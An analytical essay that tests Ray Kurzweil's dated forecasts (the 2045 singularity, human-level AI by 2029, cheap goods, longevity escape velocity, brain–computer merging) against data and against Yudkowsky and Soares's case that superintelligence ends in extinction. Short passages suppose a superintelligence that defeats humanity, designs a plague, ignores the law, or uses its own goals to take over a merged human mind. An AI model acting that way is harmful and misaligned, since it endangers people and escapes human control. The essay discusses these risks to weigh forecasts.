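The decade Kurzweil allows for software is the weakest step in his forecast. He argued that the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling every year, so understanding of the brain would grow exponentially too. But doubling the number of brain images does not necessarily double understanding of how people think, and Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen disputed that this understanding was growing exponentially. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that Kurzweil never converts the claimed growth into a number of years or compares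 it with progress in hardware.

Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045 by comparing the computing power of machines with that of all human brains. He estimated that ten billion brains, each performing 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, perform 10<sup>26</sup> in total. He expected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per second and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times $1,000. One year's new machines would then perform 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second, as many as all human brains. He didn't think this would be enough for a singularity, so he set it in the mid-2040s, when he expected $1,000 to buy 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second. Each year's new machines would then perform 10<sup>35</sup>, a billion times as many as all human brains.

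AI Impacts could not see why machines would transform the world when they had a billionfold advantage over human brains, but not when they equaled them in the early 2030s. A billionfold advantage might work as an upper bound, since something drastic should have happened by then. Kurzweil also compares the machines built in one year with all existing brains, although this matters less if computers last only a few years.

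There is a bigger problem with the growth rate. To go from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> in about 13 years, price-performance has to double thirty times, or once every five months. Kurzweil expected such speeds because the doubling time had been shrinking. By his figures it was three years before 1950, two years until 1966 and about one year by 2001. He fitted this formula to the data, for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

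10<sup>6 × 3.4<sup>(year − 1900)/100</sup> − 11</sup>

Kurzweil's formula implies that price-performance would grow about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he reports that it grew about 11,200-fold. That is 13.5 doublings in 18 years, or one every sixteen months, the same doubling time he gives in the book. Growth was still exponential, but it slowed down, while his formula implied that it would speed up.

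By the same formula, $1,000 should have bought 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second in 2023. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* lists recent chips for which $1,000 buys around 10<sup>14</sup>, and only in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. The hardware was therefore about a hundred times more expensive than Kurzweil had predicted. But in the 2024 book he also lowers his estimate of the brain's computation from 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second, so $1,000 still buys the equivalent of a brain by the date he predicted. The lower estimate is defensible, because two of his three estimates in 2005 supported it. If he had kept the higher one, the expected date would be around 2032.

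The revision does not rescue the calculation for 2045:

| | Kurzweil in 2005 | His 2024 brain estimate and doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| One brain (calculations per second) | 10<sup>16</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Ten billion brains | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| What $1,000 must buy for the singularity | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| When it does | Mid-2040s | About 2067 |

The last column starts from 10<sup>14</sup> for $1,000 in 2023 and doubles it 33 times, once every sixteen months. If the world spent ten trillion dollars a year on computing instead of one trillion, the date would be only four or five years earlier.

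Kurzweil nevertheless keeps 2045 and refers readers to the 2005 book for the reasons. But *The Singularity Is Nearer* predicts something more modest for that year, a millions-fold extension of the mind. At the present rate of improvement, $1,000 would buy about 100,000 brains' worth of computing in 2045, so a millionfold extension would cost around $10,000. At least in terms of hardware, this is much easier to believe than the earlier prediction of a billionfold advantage over the whole human race.

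### Can hardware date a software problem?

Yudkowsky objects to more than the doubling time. "AI is a software problem," he told Horgan in 2016, and he did not think anyone could time it with Moore's law. The only threshold he cared about was the point where AI can strongly improve itself. He thought this couldn't be far above the human level, since humans can do computer science, but nobody had a graph of progress towards it. He added that ignorance is no reason to think it is far away, and that people who don't know should spread their guesses over a wide range of dates, including early ones.

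Yudkowsky developed the argument in December 2021 in "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". His main target was a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, who had used several biological quantities to estimate the computing needed for transformative AI. He pointed out that Moravec had used a similar method in 1988 and expected the hardware for human-level AI around 2010. He thought such estimates fail because evolved brains and engineered machines use resources in different ways, so the computing a brain needs is a poor guide to how much an AI needs. In his view, that amount depends on what the AI's designers know. They might need a million times as much computing as the brain with crude methods, or less than the brain with very good ones.

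Later measurements support him on how much software matters. In "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability with about a sixth as much computing each year. With Kurzweil's doubling time of sixteen months for hardware, a dollar buys about 1.7 times as much computing each year. Over five years at these rates, better algorithms would cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability nearly 8,000-fold, and better hardware would cut it about 13-fold.

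Adding the sixfold gain to the calculation in the table makes effective computing grow about tenfold a year and moves the date from 2067 to 2033. This is not a good forecast either, because nobody knows whether algorithms will keep improving at that rate for a decade. But the method cannot establish 2045, because including software changes its answer by 34 years.

Still, hardware trends can help predict timing, and Yudkowsky's objection is too strong if it means they can't. Kurzweil recalls that in 1964 Frank Rosenblatt showed him an early neural network with one layer, which failed to recognize letters when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt thought that feeding its output through more layers would solve this, but he died in 1971 without having tested the idea. Networks with many layers needed more computing and data than researchers could afford. Between 1969 and 2016 computing became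 2.8 billion times cheaper, and networks with many layers started to beat every other approach. In 1964, researchers could have used the hardware trend to estimate roughly when they would be able to test Rosenblatt's idea, though not whether it was right.

The reason for expecting human-level AI by 2029 has also changed. In 2005 Kurzweil thought the software would come from reverse engineering the brain. Developers instead trained large networks that resemble brains only loosely, as Yudkowsky had expected when he compared strong AI to airplanes that don't look like birds. If human-level AI does arrive by 2029, Kurzweil will have predicted the date correctly despite being largely wrong about how it would be built.

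Yudkowsky's complaint that Kurzweil extends his curve past the arrival of superhuman AI also applies to the sixteen years between 2029 and 2045. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts how Yudkowsky imagined minds that run a million times faster than humans, so that a year's thinking takes them 31 seconds. He asked why they would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of computer chips.

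### Why Yudkowsky and Soares give no date

Yudkowsky and Soares think the arrival of superintelligence depends on details nobody can foresee, such as when someone finds a better training method or how much money investors will risk. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" gives two examples of how badly even inventors predict their own inventions. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

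Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome can be predicted even when the timing can't, because many paths lead to it. Nobody can say when or at which bend a drunk driver will go off a mountain road, but one can predict a crash if he keeps driving. They think superintelligence built with current methods ends in extinction, no matter who builds it or when. In the 2021 post, Yudkowsky called naming particular years a harmful habit of thought, although he admitted that his own behavior suggested a median well before 2050.

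Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently predict an outcome without giving a date, but they have to support their forecast entirely by argument. People know the danger of drunk driving from many past crashes, whereas nobody has ever seen a superintelligence. Their forecast is also hard to prove wrong. If human-level AI has not arrived by the end of 2029, Kurzweil will clearly have been wrong. If humanity is still alive in 2040 and nobody has built a superintelligence, that will not disprove Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast.

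### Kurzweil's record

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made predictions for 2009. He later reviewed 147 of them and counted 127 as correct, or 86 percent. In an earlier review, he counted 102 out of 108 as correct.

Armstrong and his colleagues asked nine volunteers to check. They divided the predictions into 172 statements and gave each volunteer the list in a random order. To be lenient about the date, they counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 assessments:

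| Verdict | Share of assessments |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Could not classify | 11% |

This makes 42 percent of the predictions true or weakly true, less than half of the 86 percent Kurzweil claimed. A less careful exercise with volunteers from another website found even more failures. Armstrong and his colleagues were still impressed by the 42 percent, because many of the predictions were specific, and anyone who makes detailed claims about a date ten years off will get many of them wrong. Kurzweil predicted, for example, that people would combine the idle computers on the internet into virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. They worried more about the 86 percent, which they took as a sign that Kurzweil doesn't learn much from his mistakes. They recommended trusting his model of exponential growth more than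 his personal judgment.

The same book's predictions for 2019 did worse. In a similar assessment that Armstrong organized in 2020, volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false and only about a quarter true or weakly true. Kurzweil had expected keyboards to become rare and people to see most images through displays in their glasses or contact lenses. His prediction that people would begin to have relationships with automated personalities, as companions, teachers and even lovers, came true, but a few years late.

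Kurzweil's forecasts are generally most accurate when they concern computers themselves and least accurate when they depend on what people choose to buy or what regulators and doctors allow, as his failed predictions about health suggest. In 2005, for example, he expected a supercomputer to reach 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011.

Chess was an early success for Kurzweil. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997. The New Republic reverses the dates, reporting that he predicted a victory over a human grandmaster for 1997 and that it happened in 1998. Computers had already beaten lesser grandmasters in the 1980s.

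Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has held up better than almost anything else he wrote that year. As late as 2018, AI experts in one survey estimated about 2060. When Kurzweil was drafting *The Singularity Is Nearer*, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected it in the 2040s or 2050s. By May 2022 they agreed with him exactly, and their estimate later fell as low as 2026, which he noted put him "technically in the slow-timelines camp". He held to an unpopular date for 25 years, and most of the field moved towards it. This does not prove him right, since the forecasters could all be wrong.

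### The bet on the Turing test

In 2002 Kurzweil also bet Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, $20,000 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, with the money going to charity. Under their rules, three judges each talk by text with one computer and three people, spending two hours with each. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to match or beat that of at least two of the people.

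In "Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a much shorter test. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When Jones and Bergen told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, judges picked it over the real human 73 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent without those instructions. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time.

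GPT-4.5 passed a reasonable version of Turing's test four years before Kurzweil's deadline, but this doesn't settle the bet, because the bet gives each judge two hours. In that time a judge could teach the machine a new game, return to something it said earlier, or question a made-up personality until it becomes inconsistent.

The experiment also weakens Kurzweil's case for using the test at all. He takes a pass in a valid test as proof that an AI has human language and common sense. But GPT-4.5 owed much of its success to playing a believable character, and nobody thought it could do every job a capable person can, so Kurzweil could win his bet before human-level AI exists.

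### Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky missed the deadlines in his 1999 plan, and his early forecasts were also wrong. Around 2001 he expected his institute's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. He had also expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010, with human extinction as the likely result.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, collected these failures in June 2022 in "On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates". He argued that Yudkowsky's record did not justify the trust many people placed in his estimates of the danger. Garfinkel also looked at the 2008 debate with Hanson, in which Yudkowsky thought that a small team with a few crucial insights might suddenly overtake the rest of the world. AI has since advanced more gradually, through large companies and enormous amounts of computing.

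This is a fair criticism of trusting Yudkowsky, but a limited one of his present views. He was about 20 when he made the worst of these predictions, and he publicly repudiated the thinking behind them long ago. Hanson did no better on one important point, since he expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains. But in his failed forecasts of 1999 and 2001, as in his 2025 position, Yudkowsky reasoned from general principles to an extreme conclusion about a technology that did not yet exist, and he was very confident.

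Yudkowsky's best recent forecast came out of a debate with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects progress to be more gradual. The two had trouble finding anything to bet on because they predicted much the same for the next few years. Christiano expected steady growth, and Yudkowsky expected growth that might look just as steady until everyone suddenly died. They finally found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. With only their reputations at stake, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that an AI would be capable of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave 8 percent.

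In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, reaching the gold-medal standard. Christiano had separately given a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither model solved it.

Yudkowsky deserves some credit, but not much. He gave the event a 16 percent probability, twice Christiano's, so by Bayes's theorem someone who had trusted them equally should now favor Yudkowsky by two to one. But he still thought failure was more likely than success. The result also concerns how fast AI learned mathematics, which has little to do with whether a superintelligence would kill people.

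In the same debate, Yudkowsky predicted that the first transformative AI would follow some discovery about how to make machines truly intelligent, rather than being GPT-3 with more parameters. Developers have added important new training methods since then, but today's leading models still descend from the GPT line. So far this looks more like what Christiano expected, though Yudkowsky could still be right about whatever comes next.

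### What 2029 still requires

The bet covers only part of what Kurzweil has predicted for 2029. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he has forecast more than once that AI will match people at every task they can do by then.

The Turing test experiment and the 2025 olympiads tested a much narrower range of skills. In a five-minute chat or a mathematics contest, someone else has chosen the task, and it has a clear end. Most jobs also require people to decide what is worth doing and whether they have done it well, which neither test measured.

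Both results still make Kurzweil's date look much more reasonable than it did in 1999, or even in 2018. But if AI lacks that kind of judgment at the end of 2029, his forecast will have been wrong, even if a chatbot has won him the bet with Kapor.

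## What does Kurzweil's promise of abundance rest on?

If AI reaches human level by 2029, Kurzweil expects it to make most physical goods cheap and then to stop people from growing frailer as they age. In the chapters of *The Singularity Is Nearer* on progress, jobs and health, he argues that information technology has been improving life for centuries, and that AI will bring its falling costs to energy, food, housing and medicine. He expects the new wealth to support people whose jobs disappear.

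### Progress as a product of information

Kurzweil begins with evidence that life has improved over the long run. Nearly 87 percent of people can read, and more than 90 percent have electricity. Life expectancy has doubled in two centuries. Extreme poverty in East Asia fell by 95 percent between 1990 and 2013, and the psychologist Steven Pinker estimates that violent deaths have fallen about 500-fold since prehistoric times. Kurzweil thinks people overlook such gains because they come too gradually to make the front page. According to the Cato Institute's review of the book, he also blames social media algorithms, which favor stories about looming crises.

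Kurzweil gives information technology much of the credit for growing abundance. The printing press, for example, made it far cheaper to share ideas. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he describes feedback loops in which wealth pays for better schools and doctors, and healthier, better-educated people create more wealth. He expects AI to speed up every part of these loops at once.

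The gains are real, but computers explain only some of them. Clean water and vaccines account for much of the rise in life expectancy, and China's market reforms did much to reduce poverty in East Asia. Kurzweil's own figures also show that cheaper computing has had only a weak effect on everything else. He reports that the hourly output of the average manufacturing worker doubled between 1992 and 2012, while computers were transforming factories. Over the same period, computing became about 10,000 times cheaper, assuming its price halved every 18 months. Some of his measures, such as literacy, can't keep growing exponentially because they can't exceed 100 percent.

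Kurzweil therefore needs a reason to think the next twenty years will be different. He argues that AI will turn the cost of physical things into a cost of information, until data makes up all the value of every product.

### From cheap computing to cheap goods

Kurzweil set out the steps in an essay for *The Economist* in June 2024, which MindBlog's *How AI will transform physical world* (2024) reproduces. He starts with energy. A ten-thousandth of the sunlight reaching Earth would cover all human consumption, and solar cells have become 99.7 percent cheaper since 1975. The remaining obstacles are the cost of the cells and of storing energy for nights and winters. He expects AI to find better materials by searching billions of candidates in simulation. For example, Google's GNoME system raised the number of known stable inorganic compounds from about 20,000 to 421,000 in November 2023. The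 new compounds are predictions, though, which chemists still have to make and test for usefulness.

Cheap energy would then lower other prices, because the cost of most goods comes from energy, labor and raw materials. Robots would cut the cost of labor and mining, and AI would find common substitutes for rare elements. Kurzweil expects people to start printing clothes in the late 2020s, and the cost to fall eventually to pennies per pound. He also cites the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler's estimate that factories building things atom by atom could make anything for about $2 per kilogram.

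The history of solar power supports part of this. The price fell 99.7 percent over 49 years, halving about every six years. Capacity grew two-million-fold, or about 21 doublings, so the price fell about 24 percent with each doubling. Many other products get cheaper this way as manufacturers gain experience. Solar power will probably keep getting cheaper even without superhuman AI, but nowhere near as fast as computing.

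Kurzweil's dates are harder to defend. In his own summary of the book, he says renewables are on track to meet all energy needs by the early 2030s. The book says they could theoretically meet the world's *electricity* needs by 2041, which is about a decade later and excludes most of the fuel burned for transport and heating. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) lists two bolder predictions for the late 2020s: vertical farms, which grow crops indoors in stacked layers, will make food prices plummet, and 3D printing will end housing shortages. Neither looks close at the end of 2026. 3D printing can make walls cheaper, but buyers in expensive cities pay largely for land and permission to build on it.

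The New Republic adds that technology has so far needed more kinds of material as it has advanced. A 1960s telephone contained 10 common elements, while a modern cell phone needs more than 50, including rare earths. Kurzweil can reply that AI will find substitutes, and it may, but his forecast depends on discoveries nobody has made yet.

### Lost jobs and a basic income

Kurzweil admits that all this will hurt many workers. He cites a 2023 estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that existing technology could automate tasks taking up 63 percent of working time in developed economies. According to the Cato Institute, he thinks half of that automation, covering nearly a third of working time, could happen by 2030 if companies adopt AI quickly. McKinsey didn't expect that much until 2045. Kurzweil also recognizes that job losses in one industry affect others. If trucks drive themselves, roadside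 motels lose customers and the clerks who handle truckers' pay lose work.

Kurzweil is optimistic partly because people have adapted before. The average American worker worked more than 2,900 hours in 1870 and about 1,765 in 2019, and new occupations replaced old ones. For people who can't retrain, he relies on the state. In 2018 he predicted that developed countries would have a *universal basic income*, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, or something equivalent by the early 2030s. He expects developing countries to follow by the end of that decade. He cites the continued rise in US social safety net spending under both parties as evidence that this is politically realistic.

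Funding a basic income is probably easier than getting voters to agree to it. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the country's output, and the richer economy that Kurzweil expects could afford it more easily. But much of today's social spending goes to the old and the sick, so its growth doesn't show that voters will agree to pay healthy people of working age who have no job. Kurzweil also says little about how governments would introduce the payment.

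Joshua Huminski, reviewing the book for Diplomatic Courier in July 2024, found a more basic problem. Kurzweil reassures workers by pointing to earlier technologies, but he also predicts that AI will change society much faster than any of them did. If he is right about the speed, history is a poor guide to how well people will cope. On his own timeline, a third of working hours could disappear by 2030, but the basic income might not come until a few years later.

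Critics also doubt that everyone would share in the abundance. The New Republic considers the social and economic chapters the weakest in the book. Kurzweil calls the perception of growing inequality and stagnant wages "misleading" because it overlooks the value people get from social media. Kurzweil (2024), in *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how*, has a better answer, at least for medicine, which he compares to mobile phones. Thirty years ago only rich people had them and they worked badly, and now there are billions of much better ones. The argument works well for products that companies can copy cheaply in huge numbers, but it leaves open how people who lose their wages will pay the rent and who will own the robots.

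Kurzweil concedes that a basic income would not replace the sense of purpose many people get from their jobs. He expects the search for purpose and meaning to become the main human struggle once material needs are met.

### Longevity escape velocity

*Longevity escape velocity* is the point at which medicine adds at least one year to remaining life expectancy each year. Kurzweil expects "the most diligent and informed people" to reach it around 2030, and in *The Economist* he gives a range of 2029 to 2035. He thinks drugs discovered with AI will keep many people alive until the 2030s. Medical nanorobots, tiny machines in the bloodstream, would then destroy pathogens, adjust hormones and repair cells. He expects them to largely overcome disease and aging by the end of the 2030s.

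Americans aged 65 could expect to live another 19.5 years on average in 2023 and 19.7 in 2024, according to Xu, Murphy and colleagues (2026) in *Mortality in the United States, 2024*. That gain of 0.2 year, or about ten weeks, is about a fifth of the 52 weeks a year that escape velocity requires.

Over a whole decade, the evidence looks worse for Kurzweil's claim that scientific progress gives the average American or Briton six to seven weeks of extra life expectancy each year. At that rate, US life expectancy at birth should have risen by more than a year between 2014 and 2024. According to CBS News' *Life expectancy in U.S. hit record high of 79 years in 2024*, it went from an earlier peak of just under 79 years to 79.0.

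| | Gain in life expectancy per year |
|---|---|
| United States, at birth, 2014–2024 | Close to zero |
| United States, at birth, 2023–2024 | About 31 weeks |
| United States, at age 65, 2023–2024 | About 10 weeks |
| Kurzweil's figure for the average person | 6 to 7 weeks |
| Kurzweil's figure for people diligent about their health | Up to 4 months |
| Longevity escape velocity | 52 weeks |

COVID-19 and drug overdoses held down life expectancy over the decade, so the net gain of zero understates what medicine achieved. But the large gain in 2024 overstates it. Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), in *United States Life Tables, 2024*, attribute 45 percent of that gain to fewer accidental deaths, a category that includes most overdoses, and 11 percent to fewer deaths from COVID-19. Fewer deaths from heart disease and cancer together account for about 15 percent.

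Kurzweil also describes escape velocity as the point where aging no longer raises a person's yearly chance of dying. In 2024 the death rate among Americans aged 75 to 84 was 2.4 times the rate among those aged 65 to 74, an increase of about 9 percent for each year of age. Death rates at every age would have to fall by about 8 percent a year to cancel this increase. In 2024 they fell by 2 percent in both groups. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports that the age-adjusted rate for the whole population fell faster, by 3.8 percent in 2024 and another 4.6 percent in 2025.

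Even escape velocity would not make anyone immortal. If people's yearly risk of dying stayed at today's average for ages 65 to 74, about 1.8 percent, they would live another 56 years on average. Kurzweil thinks the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born. For people to live that long on average, their yearly risk would have to stay at that of a 20-year-old American man, about one in a thousand. Nanorobots would therefore have to make old people young again, which is harder than keeping them from getting worse.

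Kurzweil has missed earlier dates for this. In 2006 he wrote in Scientific American's *Reprogramming Biology* that within 15 years medicine would add more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year. By 2021 the pandemic had pushed US life expectancy below 76.5. *Machines of Loving Grace* recounts his 2009 claim that by 2024, the year he turned 76, technology would be able to rejuvenate him to a biological age of 40.

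Kurzweil's best defense is that his current forecast depends on human-level AI, which he never expected before 2029. That is reasonable, but in 2006 he was relying on exponential progress in genetics, and that progress happened. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $50 million in 2003 to $399 in 2023, but using genetic data to extend life proved much harder than lowering that cost, and American life expectancy barely rose between 2013 and 2023.

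### How far AI speeds up the whole job

AI is already very good at some of the thinking that medicine requires. In a study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, Microsoft tested its system MAI-DxO against generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis ("Building Medical Superintelligence", Microsoft AI, October 2026). On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80 percent of the time and the physicians 47 percent. If these results hold up with real patients, expert diagnosis could soon become as cheap as Kurzweil expects, though correct diagnosis alone doesn't cure diseases such as Alzheimer's.

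Designing proteins is closer to finding cures. In "GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities" (November 2026), OpenAI showed that its general-purpose models could do work that usually requires specialized biology models, although specialized models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11 percent of the designs bound, according to "OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets" (UA.News, November 2026), which summarizes a *Nature* news report. This is impressive given how many proteins are possible, but most of the designs failed, and researchers needed laboratory tests to find out which. Besides binding to its target, a drug has to reach the right tissue, do something useful there and cause no serious harm.

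When AI speeds up one part of a job, final output can rise much less. In software development, the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?" (September 2026).

A simple formula shows how this can happen. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, output grows by a factor of

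1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

For example, suppose AI made coding 2.8 times faster and changed nothing else about producing a release. If releases then rose by 30 percent, *p* would be about 0.36, meaning that coding made up a little over a third of the work. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56 percent. Kurzweil would answer that AI will soon do the rest of the work too. This is plausible for software, since nearly all of the work happens on computers.

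It is less plausible for medicine. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and eight to test. If AI could design it instantly, patients would still wait eight years. Kurzweil therefore wants to speed up testing too. He expects that by the end of the 2020s biological simulators will produce some key safety and efficacy data within hours, and that they will eventually replace trials on people. He admits that a simulation might make a dangerous drug look safe and that bureaucracies will resist, but he expects the technology to be adopted anyway.

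Econlib's *Ray Kurzweil on How AI Will Transform Energy, Manufacturing, and Medicine* accepts Kurzweil's case on energy and manufacturing but objects that he underestimates the power of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over which drugs people can take. In Kurzweil's defense, the FDA has already begun to consider simulation results. A physician who commented on the article pointed out that the agency's own review takes only about ten months, or six for priority drugs. Most of the delay comes from clinical trials, and without them, he said, he wouldn't know what dose to prescribe or whether a drug was better than the alternatives.

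The biggest obstacle may be biology rather than regulation. Nobody understands the human body well enough to simulate all of it accurately, and researchers will have to learn much of what is missing from experiments on living tissue. Kurzweil agrees that this will take much more laboratory work. It also takes years to find out whether a treatment for aging makes people live longer. Doctors could measure biological age instead, but they would first have to show that lowering it extends life.

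Research can also get harder as a field advances, even in computing. *Machines of Loving Grace* cites economists who found that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Human-level AI would help a great deal, because companies could run millions of copies of a good researcher, choose experiments better and run many more at once. This makes much faster medical progress likely if such AI arrives and works as intended, but gives little reason to expect escape velocity by 2035.

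### What Yudkowsky and Soares accept

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a superintelligence could bring about a world like the one Kurzweil describes if it did what people wanted. MIRI has said that never building superhuman AI would be tragic, and Bensinger thought the hope for rapid abundance was a sound part of Kurzweil's thinking.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires an AI with similar abilities. To defeat humanity, it would have to do research and build things much better than people can, and a machine that understood cells well enough to cure cancer could also design a plague. Critics who doubt that intelligence can get around slow experiments and scarce materials therefore challenge both books. The objection about regulation applies only to Kurzweil, because the FDA can delay a company's drug but can't stop an AI that ignores the law.

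The two sides disagree about whether a superintelligence *would* use its abilities for people's benefit. In his chapters on abundance, Kurzweil mostly assumes that it would. If he is right, any delay will mean deaths that a superintelligence could have prevented, but if he is wrong, making AI more capable only makes it more dangerous. Falling solar prices and better diagnoses can't settle whether he is right, because they show what AI can help people do while people are still in charge of it.

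## Would merging with AI keep people safe, as Kurzweil expects?

Kurzweil expects superintelligence to benefit people mainly because he expects people to be part of it. "It won't be us versus AI," he said in an interview for TWiT's *Beyond AGI*. If he is right, nobody will have to control a separate, more intelligent machine, because the most intelligent minds will be human minds with computers attached. But merging can protect people only if they do it before any separate AI becomes dangerous, and if the combined minds still want what the people wanted before they merged.

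### From brain links to a millionfold mind

The merger would begin with *brain–computer interfaces*, devices that pass signals between a brain and a computer. Kurzweil expects that within about a decade, simple ones will affect daily life as much as smartphones do now. In the 2030s, he expects people to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to simulated neurons on remote computers. He thinks the extra layers would allow more abstract ideas than anyone can have today. In a passage posted on Goodreads' *The Singularity Is Nearer Quotes*, he compares this to the last time our ancestors gained more neocortex, two million years ago, when "we became humans". He thinks artists might also put a character's raw thoughts directly into the audience's brains.

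Current brain implants require surgery. According to *We Are the Borg*, science writer Sam Kean's review in The American Scholar, Kurzweil suggests injecting billions of nanobots into the bloodstream so they can travel to the brain and place electrodes there. Kurzweil calls this noninvasive, but Kean disagrees.

In *The Promise and Peril of AI* (2024), an essay adapted from the book, Kurzweil expects human thinking to be largely nonbiological by the late 2030s. He reasons that the computer part of a mind will keep growing while the biological part stays the same size. In 2005 he estimated that nonbiological intelligence doubles every year.

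Suppose that in 2032 the nonbiological part of someone's mind has 1 percent of the capacity of the biological part. If it doubles every year, it overtakes the biological part in late 2038, which fits Kurzweil's date. By 2045 it has doubled 13 times and has about 82 times the capacity of the biological part (0.01 × 2<sup>13</sup>). A millionfold expansion would take almost 27 doublings in the same 13 years.

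| Doubling time | Nonbiological part in 2045, compared with the biological part |
|---|---|
| 16 months (Kurzweil's 2024 figure for computing per dollar) | About 9 times |
| 12 months (his 2005 figure) | About 82 times |
| 6 months | About 670,000 times |

Kurzweil can avoid this problem if people start with much more than 1 percent. He expects the nonbiological part to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part once people connect to the cloud. Computing is unlikely to be the obstacle, since he estimates that $1,000 bought slightly more than one brain's worth of computing in 2023 and will buy about 7 million brains' worth by 2053. Someone with enough money could rent an enormous number of virtual neurons at once, but the number that could usefully think together with a living brain depends on the link between them.

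### Brain–computer interfaces in 2026

The link between the brain and AI is the least developed part of Kurzweil's plan. MIT Media Lab's *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes neural interface technology as "nascent" and not yet advanced enough for researchers to study a real union of brain and AI by experiment.

Existing devices mostly help people with paralysis or other disabilities. In "An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis" (2024), Card and colleagues placed 256 electrodes in the brain of a man who could barely speak because of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. A computer turned his attempts at speech into words with about 97 percent accuracy, at roughly 32 words a minute. This was a great improvement for him, but people usually talk at around 150. The computer decoded what he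 was trying to say but added nothing to his thinking. By Kurzweil's count of 100 billion neurons in the brain, the implant had one electrode for about every 400 million of them.

Some people in the AI industry are still confident. The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix said at the TED 2026 conference in Vancouver that the merger of humans and AI was about to begin (Center for Genetics and Society, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2017 that a merge was "probably our best-case scenario". Kurzweil expects the important steps in the 2030s, so he has not missed a deadline. But going from hundreds of electrodes to billions of nanobots in ten or fifteen years would require a kind of machine that nobody has built, and then proof that it is safe to put into healthy brains.

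### Would the result still be "us"?

Kurzweil thinks a person is a pattern of information rather than a particular piece of matter. He points out that a neuron replaces about half of its mitochondria, which supply its energy, in a month, and that the proteins that power its connections last two to five days. He concludes that the brain replaces almost all of its material within a few months, yet nobody thinks the person has become someone else. He compares this to the Ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about a ship whose owners replace it plank by plank. If people survive the replacement of their proteins, he sees no reason they wouldn't survive having their neurons gradually replaced with electronic parts that do the same work.

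According to The New Republic, Kurzweil thinks subjective experience probably comes from the complex way the brain arranges information, so a digital copy wouldn't need every protein of the original, just as a picture file looks the same on a floppy disk as on a USB drive. He admits that nobody yet knows how much detail a copy of a brain would need, and expects researchers to spend the next two decades finding out. Philosophers such as John Searle, who denied that running a program is enough to produce understanding, would say no amount of detail is enough. If Searle was right, people who replaced their whole brains with software would die without anyone noticing.

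Even if Kurzweil is right about all of this, he has shown only that a person can survive having parts replaced. In a merger, people would mostly add parts. If the added part were an AI vastly larger than the original mind, with goals of its own, the person might survive but would no longer decide what the combined system does.

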